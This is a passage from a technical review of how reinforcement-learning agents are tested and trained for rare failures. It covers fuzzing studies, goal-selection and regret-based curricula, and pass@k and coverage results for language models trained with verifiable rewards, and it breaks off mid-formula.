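The best evidence in reinforcement learning comes from comparing searches with and without coverage guidance. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious bugs in the original MDPFuzz code and rewrote the program. They then compared it with a version that ignored coverage, on seven tasks with 5,000 tests each. The version without coverage found at least as many faults in every task, including 33% more in a driving simulator and nearly three times as many in an aircraft collision-avoidance system. In most tasks, the coverage-guided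 version spent more time calculating coverage than testing the agent.

Both versions beat random testing in six of the seven tasks. In the seventh, a lunar landing task, all three methods did equally well. The agent in that task had the rarest failures, at about 0.5% of starts, which suggests that these methods may not beat random testing when failures are even rarer.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzers with random testing, giving each 12 hours per task. It counted a failure only if a separate, more reliable policy succeeded in the same situation, which excludes most cases where no policy could have succeeded. The table shows how many distinct failures four of the methods found, with the share of tests that produced one in brackets.

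| Method | Hill climbing | Two-legged walking | City driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.9%) | 8,026 (1.8%) | 157 (6.6%) |
| MDPFuzz, updated version | 5,861 (1.3%) | 11,945 (3.3%) | 291 (15.2%) |
| QDFuzz, which looks for varied failures | 5,455 (1.2%) | 7,330 (5.6%) | 195 (9.0%) |
| SeqDivFuzz, which looks for varied state sequences | 1,048 (1.2%) | 97 (1.3%) | 77 (3.8%) |

Kang and colleagues attribute the low number of failures SeqDivFuzz found to its reliance on state coverage. In the walking task, speed explains much of the gap between SeqDivFuzz and random testing, since SeqDivFuzz ran about 7,400 tests and random testing ran 445,000. In the driving task, both ran more than 2,000 tests, but SeqDivFuzz found only half as many failures as random testing, though its results varied greatly between runs.

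The total number of failures found may be the wrong measure for rare failures, because thousands of similar falls can have a single cause. When Kang and colleagues grouped failures in the walking task by the situations that triggered them, the failures found by SeqDivFuzz formed eight groups on average, while those found by every other method formed two. A separate 2024 study by Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues also found that a search designed for variety revealed more diverse faults. Searching for variety may therefore help find new kinds of failure, even if it finds fewer failures in total.

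The fuzzers also found failures from almost entirely different starting situations, so each missed most of what the others found. A tester who used only one could easily overestimate how thoroughly the agent had been tested. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a group of policies to select solvable, varied and difficult test cases from a pool that any testing method can generate. These tests are meant to reveal typical flaws, so they could still miss a weakness specific to one agent.

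None of these experiments directly tested whether an agent that passes a high-coverage test is less likely to fail in deployment. The agents in the 2026 comparison failed in at least 1% of random tests, about 100 times as often as a blocked corridor diverts the robot into the dock.

### Situations that no test includes

All the probability estimates above refer to a stated distribution of situations. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) makes this explicit for driving. It defines the failure probability as

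P₀(f(X) ≤ γ),

where X is a traffic situation, f(X) measures how safely the car handles it, γ is the minimum acceptable level, and P₀ is the distribution of standard traffic conditions. A situation to which P₀ gives zero probability adds nothing to the result, however badly the car would handle it.

A gap in the proposal is easier to fix than a gap in P₀. If a situation is in P₀ but the proposal gives it zero probability, the tests never include it, and reweighting can't correct for that. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025), which tests how a model's predictions respond to different actions, samples all actions equally by default to avoid such gaps. He and colleagues also avoid them by giving every scenario an equal chance, but only among the scenarios on their list.

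If the situation is missing from P₀ itself, its weight is zero even when the tester happens to include it. Let r be the share of deployment episodes that involve situations missing from the test distribution. Then

true failure probability = (1 − r) · P_test + r · P_missing,

where P_test and P_missing are the failure probabilities in the two groups. If the test building never has a blocked corridor, P_test for falls from the ramp is zero. If the robot also falls every time it is diverted, the true probability is r, which the test results can't reveal.

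A company can estimate r by monitoring deployment. If m independent episodes include no situation from outside the test distribution, the 95% upper bound on r is about 3/m. Bounding r this way takes just as many episodes as before, and the bound holds only while conditions stay the same.

A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 showed how conditions can change for many vehicles at once. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo said the procedure had worked during smaller outages.

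Suppose a tester had sent one simulated car through a dark junction 100,000 times, with confirmation always arriving promptly. The test could have measured how well a car crosses such a junction. However the cars' software was trained, though, the test would have provided no information about the backlog, which depended on how many other cars were requesting confirmation at the same time. The 3/n rule would also have been misleading, because it assumes that episodes fail independently, and the power cut affected many cars together.

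## Does choosing different training goals or starting states fix the problem?

A designer who can't predict every unusual situation can still make the agent practise a wider range of them. Several methods do this automatically by choosing the agent's goals, starting states or whole environment as training goes on. They differ mainly in how they choose, which largely determines whether the delivery robot would ever enter the loading dock during training and whether it would learn to get out.

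### Choosing goals the agent has rarely reached

Skew-Fit, the method of Pong and colleagues, favours states that the agent has seldom visited. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent pursues a batch of goals, and the algorithm collects the states it reaches.
2. A generative model, a network that learns to produce examples like those in its training data, estimates how common each state s is. This estimate is q(s).
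3. The algorithm draws a new sample from the collected states, giving each one the weight q(s)^α, where α is negative.
4. The algorithm trains the generative model on the new sample, and the model supplies the goals for the next round.

If the estimates are exact, a state that makes up a share p of the data has a share proportional to p^(1+α) in the new sample. With α = 0, the shares stay the same. With α = −½, a state that was 100 times rarer than another is only 10 times rarer in the new sample. With α = −1, all visited states are equally likely.

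In the earlier example, the robot visited the dock once in 10,000 episodes of 50 moves, and the dock made up 1 in 100,000 of the data. If the robot passed through five dock cells on that visit, then with α = −1 all 65 visited cells are equally likely to be chosen as goals, so 1 goal in 13 is in the dock. With α = −½, about 1 goal in 1,100 is in the dock.

Pong and colleagues proved that the goals can become uniform over all valid states, even if nobody knows in advance which states are valid. They showed that if every round that starts with non-uniform goals raises the entropy of the goals, the entropy approaches its maximum. They also showed that the weights do raise the entropy if α is close enough to zero and log q(s) is positively correlated with the logarithm of the true frequency. The generative model can therefore be inaccurate as long as it tends to rate common states as more common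 than rare ones.

The result rests on several further assumptions:

- Each round collects an unlimited number of states.
- The agent has some chance of reaching every valid state.
- The states that the agent reaches are at least as evenly spread as the goals it pursues.
- Small changes in the goals cause only small changes in the states reached, and the model responds smoothly to its data.

The robot satisfies the second assumption in principle, because random moves can take it into the dock. But with a finite number of episodes, the data may contain no dock cell, and reweighting can't add a state that is missing from the sample. The third assumption fails if the robot receives goals in the dock but keeps driving along the corridor. The theorem also gives no limit on the number of rounds.

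Skew-Fit has explored well in practice. In a test where a simulated four-legged robot had to learn to navigate a labyrinth, it was the only method compared that made significant progress, over six training runs. On a real robot arm that saw only camera images, Skew-Fit opened a door occasionally after three hours of training and almost every time after five and a half. The same learning method without Skew-Fit took five hours to begin opening the door, but each version was trained only once on the real robot.

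### MEGA and the edge of the known area

MEGA, from Pitis and colleagues, also favours rare goals but picks only the rarest. It draws 100 candidates from the goals the agent has already achieved, removes those the agent probably can't reach, according to its value estimates, and selects the one with the lowest estimated density. Once the agent reaches that goal, it acts more randomly, which may lead it to new states.

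Entropy explains the choice. If the agent adds a small share η of new data, all at goal g, the entropy of its achieved goals changes by approximately

η · [−log p(g) − H],

where p(g) is the goal's current share and H is the current entropy. The increase is greatest where p(g) is smallest. For a robot that spreads its time evenly over 60 route cells, another visit to one of them adds nothing, since −log(1/60) and H are both about 4.1. A dock cell that appears once in 500,000 moves has −log p(g) ≈ 13.1, so a visit there adds about 9η. This argument assumes that the agent reaches whatever goal it pursues, which is why MEGA removes the goals that seem out of reach.

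At first, MEGA would return to the dock less often than Skew-Fit, because a dock cell appears among the 100 candidates in only about 1 episode in 1,000. When one appears, MEGA will almost certainly choose it. A single deliberate 25-move visit would multiply the dock's share of the data by six.

Pitis and colleagues tested MEGA on four tasks with three training runs each. In a maze where a point had to travel from one corner to the opposite one, MEGA succeeded after about 2,000 episodes. None of the other goal-selection rules solved this maze within a million steps. One of them, much like Skew-Fit, spread its goals almost evenly over the places already reached. Most of those goals lay well inside the familiar area, so pursuing them did little to extend it. The best earlier method had taken about 7.5 million steps, almost 100 times as many as MEGA.

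Such a large gain is possible because goal selection can break a long chain of unlikely moves into stages. Each of the three moves into the dock has a 1 in 40 chance, so the chance of making all three is 1 in 64,000. Suppose the robot's goals specify both its cell and how many entry moves it has just made. "One entry move made" is then a goal the robot has reached, but only rarely, so a method that favors rarely reached goals sends it back there to try the second move. If the robot can return reliably to each stage, it needs about 40 attempts per stage, or 120 in all. If its goals specify only the cell, the first two moves don't count as reaching anything new, and most of this advantage disappears.

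Sending an agent towards unfamiliar goals can also cause problems. In a task where a robot arm stacked two blocks, MEGA's performance started to get worse after about 5 million steps. The table had no walls, and the agent had begun to pursue goals beyond the table's edge. Pitis and colleagues warn that an agent left to choose its own goals may start to choose unsafe ones. The delivery robot could fall off the loading ramp a thousand times in a simulator with little harm, but in a real building, a rule that sends it to the least familiar places could cause the accidents that the training is meant to prevent.

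OMEGA is the variant that gradually returns to the designer's goals as the agent's achieved goals come to cover them. It stayed stable on the stacking task, but in the earlier example it stopped exploring without having visited the dock.

Pitis and colleagues suggested, based on maps of achieved goals in one maze, that their agents would cope better than others if the designer's goals changed, but they did not test this.

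### Why uniform practice may be the wrong target

Skew-Fit aims for equal practice in every state, and MEGA also aims for the highest possible entropy. Neither takes account of how likely a state is in deployment or how much damage a failure there would do. In an earlier example, a million deliveries included 10,000 ordinary failures and 100 falls from the ramp, each as bad as 100 late parcels. The dock's share of practice depends on what the designer wants to reduce:

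| Practice in proportion to | Dock's share |
|---|---|
| Number of cells | 40% |
| Number of failures | 1% |
| Harm from failures | 50% |

The first and last figures are close only by coincidence. If the dock had four cells and the same ramp, the robot would spend 6% of its time on the dock under uniform practice. If the building also had a harmless storeroom of 1,000 cells, the robot would spend about 90% of its time on the storeroom.

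The result also depends on which variables describe a goal. Pitis and colleagues note that changing the scale of the goal variables can change the entropy, and attribute much of MEGA's success to goals that were directly relevant to the task. In Florensa and colleagues' experiments with a four-legged robot, the robot's full state had 41 numbers, but a goal specified only two, for its position on the floor. A robot could practise reaching every position without ever practising how to recover from an awkward posture.

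Spreading visits can lower the return as well. Suppose the designer rewards the final policy for its average return plus β times the entropy of its choice of route. The best policy then takes each route with a probability proportional to exp(return/β). If the direct route earns 1 and a detour through the dock earns 0.8, the robot behaves as follows:

| β | Trips through the dock | Average return |
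|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Almost none | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 12% | 0.98 |
| 1 | 45% | 0.91 |

A goal-conditioned robot can avoid this loss by pursuing varied goals in training and only the designer's goals in deployment. ROVER also separates the two stages, exploring before any reward is given, so it has no reward to lose while exploring. The robot's wider practice still takes extra training time.

### Choosing goals of medium difficulty

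Other methods choose goals based on how often the agent succeeds. If it never reaches a goal, or always does, every attempt earns the same reward and there is little to learn from. Florensa and colleagues therefore train on goals with a success rate between 10% and 90%. These goals are difficult to find because the set keeps changing, so their method, Goal GAN, learns to generate them. A *discriminator* network learns from the agent's recent results to recognise goals of the right difficulty, and a *generator* network learns to turn random numbers into goals that the discriminator accepts.

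In a maze with several branching paths, the agent's average success over all reachable goals rose from 1.4% in the first round of training to 53% in the tenth and 98% in the hundredth. Averaged over ten runs, the four-legged robot learned faster with Goal GAN than with uniformly chosen goals. Only about 20% of Goal GAN's training goals were of the right difficulty at any time, but that was evidently enough. A third of the goals came from a store of earlier ones, so that the agent wouldn't forget what it had mastered.

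Goal GAN would have trouble with the dock. While the robot enters only by chance, its success rate on dock goals is far below 10%, so the method classes them as too hard. The best opportunity comes at the start of training, when a robot moving completely at random makes the first entry move on a quarter of its attempts. If the goals record that move, this is within the range of success rates the method accepts.

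Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2023), in *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, replace the fixed thresholds with a smooth preference. Their method, SVGG, trains a network to predict the agent's chance of reaching each goal. It then moves 100 candidate goals, called particles, towards areas where the predicted chance is near one half. The particles repel each other, which keeps them spread out. A second model keeps them within the area the agent has reached.

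Once the agent seems to have mastered everything, the particles spread out evenly, so one may land in a place where the prediction network is wrong, perhaps because the agent has forgotten how to get there. The agent's failed attempts to reach that place then correct the prediction and attract more particles. MEGA lacks this mechanism. Castanet and colleagues found that its success levelled off in almost every environment, and they explain that it can't direct practice at places the agent has reached but not mastered.

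They also proved that, under idealised conditions, an area will eventually contain a particle if its diameter is at least

√d · D/(m^(1/d) − 1),

where m is the number of particles, d is the number of goal variables and D is the diameter of the smallest convex shape that contains the area already reached. With 100 particles on a floor plan, this is about 16% of D. If the robot's building is a square of 10 by 10 cells, the limit is about 2.2 cells, so the guarantee could cover a whole dock but not a single cell. With six goal variables, as in the block-stacking task, the limit is more than twice D, so the guarantee covers nothing. Bringing it back to 16% would take about 20 million particles.

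One of their experiments resembles the blocked corridor. The researchers added walls to the environment after the agents had reached their best performance. Over four runs per method, SVGG recovered to its previous best, while MEGA and Goal GAN levelled off below their previous bests. However, all the agents kept training after the walls appeared, which a delivery robot that stops learning before deployment could not do.

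### When rare goals are too hard to teach anything

*Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration*, by Tarbouriech and colleagues, compares three rules for choosing goals in a grid of 52 states. The agent starts in a room with 48 of them. The other four form a second room, which the agent can enter only from the starting cell, with a probability of 0.001 per move. The agent has 1,000 episodes of 50 steps. One rule chooses goals uniformly, another chooses them in inverse proportion to how often the agent has visited them, and the third is the researchers' own rule, AdaGoal.

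The rarity rule kept choosing goals in the second room. It gives an unvisited state a weight of 10 and a state with 1,000 visits a weight of 0.001. If the second room were still unvisited when every other state had 1,000 visits, its four states would receive 99.9% of the goals. Almost all of those episodes would fail, and the agent would learn nothing about reaching the room because getting in involves no skill. Skew-Fit and MEGA are less prone to this problem because they only choose goals from places the agent has already been, but one lucky entry could be enough to cause it.

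AdaGoal keeps two estimates for each goal g. D(g) is an optimistic estimate of how many steps the agent needs to get there from the start, and E(g) is an upper bound on the error of that estimate. In each episode, the agent pursues

the goal with the largest E(g) among those with D(g) ≤ L,

where L is the longest trip that the designer cares about. Goals that are clearly easy have a small error. Goals that turn out to be very hard eventually exceed L. In the experiment L was 40, and AdaGoal learned to ignore the second room and practise the most distant parts of the first.

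Whether it is sensible to ignore a rare place depends on why it is rare. The second room is rare because nothing the agent does makes entry likely, while the dock is rare only because the robot seldom makes the three necessary moves. A robot that knows those moves gets in every time. AdaGoal starts by treating every state as close, so it would test untried moves until it found the dock or had good evidence that the dock was far away. It is the only one of these rules that doesn't need a lucky first visit, but it needs a list of the possible goals and an action that returns the agent to the start from anywhere.

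Tarbouriech and colleagues proved that AdaGoal needs a number of steps roughly proportional to

L³ · S · A/ε²,

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and ε is the permitted excess in the average length of a trip. They also proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. For the robot, with 100 cells, five actions including the reset, L = 20 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 40 billion steps before constants and logarithms. The robot should need far fewer, since its moves always have the same result and each would need testing only once.

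Training on goals that are too far away is a problem for neural networks too. The researchers approximated AdaGoal by training three value networks and favouring goals for which the networks' estimates differed. In two simulated robot-arm tasks with five runs each, this worked better than choosing goals uniformly. The advantage was especially clear when the training goals came from a wider area than the test goals, because uniform selection used many episodes on goals outside the test area.

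### When the agent sees only images

An agent that gets its observations from a camera needs a way to describe a goal. A common solution is a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks in which one compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and the other reconstructs the image from the code. The agent can then generate a goal by drawing a random code.

Choosing goals by drawing random codes can trap the agent in familiar places. A network that learns from the agent's own images may use most of its codes for common images, so a randomly drawn code usually represents a familiar place. The agent goes there and collects more images of it, and the imbalance persists. In one of the mazes in Castanet and colleagues' 2025 paper, an agent of this kind got stuck at the first U-turn, and its autoencoder had no useful codes for the area beyond.

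Their method, DRAG, adds a third network that gives each stored image x a weight r(x). The autoencoder tries to make the weighted average of −log p(x) as small as possible, where p(x) is the likelihood that it assigns to the image. The weighting network tries to make

the average of r(x) · [−log p(x)] − λ · r(x) · log r(x)

as large as possible, while keeping the average weight at 1. It therefore emphasises images that the autoencoder represents badly, and λ limits how far it can go. The autoencoder then has to improve on those images, which gives them a larger share of the codes and makes them more likely to become goals.

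If every image could have its own independent weight, the best weights would be proportional to p(x)^(−1/λ). As Castanet and colleagues point out, this is Skew-Fit with α = −1/λ. A small change in the autoencoder can change these weights abruptly. A slowly trained network gives similar images similar weights, which makes training more stable.

The experiments compared the methods in four mazes and in a task where a robot arm started boxed in by walls, with six runs of 4 million steps each. DRAG reached more of the test goals than Skew-Fit or the unweighted autoencoder. Skew-Fit often escaped the area where the unweighted autoencoder got stuck, but its results were unstable.

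The researchers then tried other goal-selection rules on top of DRAG. Adding MEGA's rule made no difference, probably because DRAG already favours unfamiliar places. A rule like Goal GAN's made the results worse because it excluded hard goals that the agent needed to explore, while SVGG's rule, which has a smoother preference among goals, improved them. But DRAG also needs the robot to visit the dock first, because it can't give extra weight to an image the robot has never taken.

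### Changing where the agent starts

All the methods so far change where the agent tries to go. Another approach starts the agent in unusual states but keeps its ordinary task. The simplest version, which KataGo's developer used against the ring attack, requires someone to know which states to use.

Explore-Go, from Weltevrede and colleagues, finds starting states without needing a list of them. In each episode, the agent first explores without regard to the task, for a random length of time between zero and a maximum K. It then attempts the ordinary task from wherever it ended up. The main policy learns only from this second part, so the method also works with algorithms that need data from their own current policy.

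The researchers first tested Explore-Go on a small cross-shaped grid, where the agent had to reach the centre. Each of the four training tasks had its own background colour and starting arm. On the best routes, the colour always indicated which way to go, so an agent could learn to respond to the colour and ignore its position. Explore-Go added up to eight random moves at the start, so the agent also saw each colour in other parts of the grid. Over 100 runs, it did significantly better than standard training when the background had a new colour. It learned more slowly but eventually did about as well on the training tasks.

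Explore-Go had mixed results on Procgen, a set of 16 video games. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game and were tested on new ones, with five runs per game. The exploration phase lasted up to 200 steps, and the main policy did not learn from those steps. Explore-Go seemed to help in three games and hurt slightly in two, with no clear difference in the other 11. In the three games where it seemed to help, objects move by themselves, so the situation changes even if the player barely moves. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploring agent often failed to find interesting places to start.

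For the delivery robot, much would depend on the exploration phase. Suppose this phase brings the robot to the dock entrance in one episode out of ten and then makes three random moves. Each move has a ¼ chance of being the right one, so the robot begins its delivery inside the dock in 1 episode out of 640. In 10,000 episodes, it would start about 16 deliveries there, which is about 100 times as often as it would visit the dock through occasional random moves.

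### Choosing whole environments by regret

A designer can also vary the environment itself, for example by generating buildings with different layouts and blockages. Each version is called a *level*. Choosing the levels where the agent fails most would waste practice on impossible ones, so some methods choose levels by *regret*, which is the best return any policy could achieve in a level minus the agent's return.

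| Hypothetical level | Frequency | Robot's success | Best possible success | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary building | 9,998 in 10,000 | 99% | 100% | 0.01 |
| Blocked corridor | 1 in 10,000 | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Blocked corridor, dead battery | 1 in 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

High regret closely matches the definition of a rare failure state, since it requires both that the agent fails and that a better policy would succeed. Regret also doesn't depend on how rare the level is. The blocked corridor lowers the robot's average success by only 0.0001, but it has by far the largest regret. A policy that keeps its regret below 0.05 in every level must therefore succeed in the blocked corridor at least 95% of the time.

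*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to agents that learn the wrong goal. In one of the paper's grid environments, a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is in the same corner in most training levels. Going to the corner therefore works almost as well as going to the cheese, and the two goals lead to different behaviour only in the rare levels where the cheese is elsewhere. The researchers proved that training that approximately maximises the average return can produce the wrong goal, while training that approximately minimises the largest expected regret can't. In their experiments, methods that chose levels by estimated regret were more robust than random selection, but they didn't always find the policy the theory describes.

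Regret is hard to estimate because the best possible return is usually unknown. Some methods instead use the best return the agent has achieved in the level. If the robot has never escaped from the dock, this estimate omits the return it could get by escaping, so a level with large regret appears to have none. Regret-based selection is also limited to levels that the designer's generator can produce. If the generator never blocks a corridor, the robot will never train with one blocked.

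### Into the dock and out again

During training, the robot needs to get into the dock and then practise leaving the dock to make an ordinary delivery. Most of the methods mainly help it get in.

| Method | Does it send the robot into the dock? | Does the robot practise getting out? |
|---|---|---|
| Skew-Fit, MEGA, DRAG | Yes, after a first visit | Only if the episode continues and the robot happens to leave |
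| OMEGA | Yes, after a first visit, until it has covered the designer's goals | As for MEGA |
| Goal GAN, SVGG | Yes, once the robot sometimes succeeds in getting there | No, because the episode ends on arrival |
| AdaGoal | Yes, even without a first visit | Not reliably, because a reset returns it to the start |
| Explore-Go | Sometimes, if the exploration phase leads there | Yes |
| Regret-based selection | Yes, if a level starts there or forces it in | Yes, if the regret estimate is good enough |

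Hindsight relabelling can provide some practice at leaving a dock. If the robot reaches a dock cell, wanders and drives back into the corridor, the algorithm can reuse those moves as a successful trip from the dock to the corridor. MEGA makes this more likely because its agents keep exploring after they reach a goal. If the episode ends as soon as the robot arrives, there are no moves out of the dock to relabel, and the robot could become very good at entering the dock without learning to leave it.

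AdaGoal's guarantee has the same gap, because it covers only trips from the starting state. Tarbouriech and colleagues compare AdaGoal with an earlier algorithm that finds near-optimal routes between any two states, as long as every state can be reached from every other. Those routes would include the way out of the dock. For a robot whose moves always have the same result, the earlier algorithm's bound is larger by a factor of about the length of the longest trip.

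A simpler remedy is to give the robot a second goal when it reaches the first, without moving it back to the start. MEGA or Skew-Fit could choose a rarely visited dock cell as the first goal, and the designer's program could then choose a delivery to an ordinary office as the second. This would combine deliberate exploration with Explore-Go's practice from unusual starts, but none of these papers tests that combination on rare failures. The robot would also have to keep making such trips until the end of training, or save the data from them. Otherwise, it could forget the way out as its routes narrowed again.

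## Does the same problem arise when language models are trained by reinforcement learning?

A similar problem arises. A language model learns little from answers it almost never produces, and training can make some of them even rarer. Nearly all the evidence concerns skill at tasks such as mathematics and programming, and little of it concerns unsafe behaviour on unusual prompts.

### What corresponds to what

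A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces the *base model*. Many then train the base model further with *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). In RLVR, the model answers a fixed set of prompts, such as maths problems, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

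| Delivery robot | Language model |
|---|---|
| Start and goal | Prompt |
| State | Prompt plus the text so far |
| Move | Next token |
| Episode | One complete answer |
| Fixed distribution of typical goals | Fixed set of training prompts |

The comparison has limits. The robot returns to the same cells thousands of times, but a long text almost never recurs, so researchers can't measure coverage by counting visited states. The robot also starts training with no knowledge of the building, while a base model may know a lot about a subject that no training prompt mentions. And a language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so no answer is outside its support. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. The practical question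 is whether the model finds one in a realistic number of attempts.

"Coverage" can therefore mean two things here. *Prompt coverage* is the range of prompts included in training, and it is low if the model will meet situations in use that no training prompt resembles. *Answer coverage* is whether good answers are probable enough for the model to produce them when it samples. In the robot example, prompt coverage is the problem if the designer never sends the robot to the loading dock, and answer coverage is the problem if the designer asks for dock deliveries but the robot enters the dock only once in 64,000 passes.

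### Pass@k and groups that teach nothing

The usual measure of answer coverage is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each answer is right with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Researchers average this over many problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k for a large k is roughly the share of problems the model can solve at all.

Suppose p is 0.001 for some problem. With 1,000 samples, the model gets at least one right answer about 63% of the time. But training typically uses small groups of samples. In a group of 16, every answer is wrong with probability 0.999^16, or about 98%.

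GRPO, a widely used algorithm, learns nothing from such a group. It gives each answer the advantage

A = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards,

with a small constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If one answer in 16 is right, its advantage is about 3.9 and each wrong answer's is about −0.26, so training strongly favours the right one. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero. At p = 0.001, the prompt would have to come up 63 times on average before one group contained a right answer. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, note that the problems at the edge of a model's ability, from which it has most to learn, are therefore the ones least likely to teach it anything.

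### The coverage principle

What the model can learn at this stage depends heavily on what the base model already does occasionally. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, studied this link through *Best-of-N* sampling, in which the model writes N answers and a checker picks the best. They define a *coverage profile*,

Cov(N) = P(π(y; x)/m(y; x) ≥ N),

where x is a random prompt, y is an answer drawn from a reference distribution π, and m is the model. This is the share of reference answers that the model makes at least N times rarer than the reference does, so lower is better. If the reference gives an answer with probability 0.5 and the model gives it with probability 0.001, the ratio is 500. The answer counts as missing for N = 100 but not for N = 1,000. Concentrability uses a similar ratio but takes its largest value, whereas the coverage profile measures how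 often the ratio is large.

Chen and colleagues proved that Best-of-N works if the model's coverage profile is good and can't work well otherwise. They also explained why the KL divergence, which pre-training aims to reduce, can be misleading. If a model gives zero probability to one rare answer, the KL divergence becomes infinite, but the coverage profile rises only by that answer's small probability in the data distribution. When they trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage better predicted pass@N for large N.

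Their main theorem shows that next-token prediction can achieve good coverage faster than the KL divergence suggests, even for long texts. The theorem assumes that the training text contains good answers to the task. The proof that good coverage is necessary applies to Best-of-N, and the researchers say the corresponding requirement for reinforcement learning is less well understood. Developers usually cannot calculate the coverage profile, because it depends on the true distribution behind the data.

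### Does training narrow what a model can solve?

Yue and colleagues started a dispute by comparing base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The trained models were more accurate on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

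An example with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving the first from 30% to 90% and lowers its chance of solving the second from 1% to 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

One objection is that a base model given hundreds of attempts may guess the right answer after faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes a version of pass@k that counts an answer only if its reasoning is also correct, and argues that RLVR does encourage correct reasoning. But guessing is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 very hard problems from one test and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where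 a guess would almost never pass every test case.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls but dispute what the fall means. They tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During training, the model became able to solve some of these, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Some of the apparent gains may be luck, since a problem that the model solves 0.1% of the time has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts.

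Their second experiment is stronger evidence. They trained a model only on prompts for which all eight of its current answers were wrong, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult tests. The model could learn from these prompts because their method gives each wrong answer a reward of −1 without comparing it with the rest of its group, so the model learns to avoid those answers and tries others. Training only on prompts the model already answered well tended to lower pass@256. Stopping early also helps. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on the same two tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

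Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the losses mainly to problems that the base model solves less than 10% of the time but would often solve within 256 attempts. Most training groups for these problems contain no right answer, while updates from easier prompts keep changing the shared network. As a result, the model can lose the rare solution before training reinforces it, much as the pendulum agent lost its second swing. Zhou's remedy is to sample eight answers from the base model and, if none is right, keep the trained model's behaviour on that prompt close to the base model's instead of applying GRPO.

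| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with Zhou's remedy | 29.0% | 73.0% |

The overall loss from GRPO is small here, but Zhou reports that pass@256 fell by 39 percentage points on the vulnerable problems. The size of that effect is uncertain because the paper reports 654 lost problems in the vulnerable group but only 201 across all groups.

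Larger models may behave differently. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model and found that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept improving. They conclude that the model first discovers solutions and later makes them more reliable. By contrast, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633 in a 14-billion-parameter model, which would be a difference of one problem on a test of 30.

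*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes how a model can also gain new abilities by practising old ones. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success on each step to 80%, it solves the whole problem about 11% of the time, and a group of 16 answers has an 84% chance of including a right one.

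Outside help can move the limit further. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues gave a model worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of its ability, then continued with GRPO on prompts of suitable difficulty. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base model, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The worked solutions came from a teacher, so the result isn't evidence that reinforcement learning alone would have found them.

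A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, concludes that the effect of training depends on how close a problem is to the base model's limits. That fits most of these results. Training can help a model solve some new problems while making it lose the ability to solve others, so both can have happened whether pass@k rises or falls.

### Polychromic objectives and altered starts

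Pass@k doesn't test whether a policy can cope when it starts somewhere unusual. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, but with small policies in grid worlds instead of large language models. They took policies that had learned from demonstrations to follow written instructions, such as going to a red ball, in buildings with several rooms, and trained them further by reinforcement learning.

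Their *polychromic objective* scores a set of n attempts together:

f = [(1/n) · Σ R(i)] · d,

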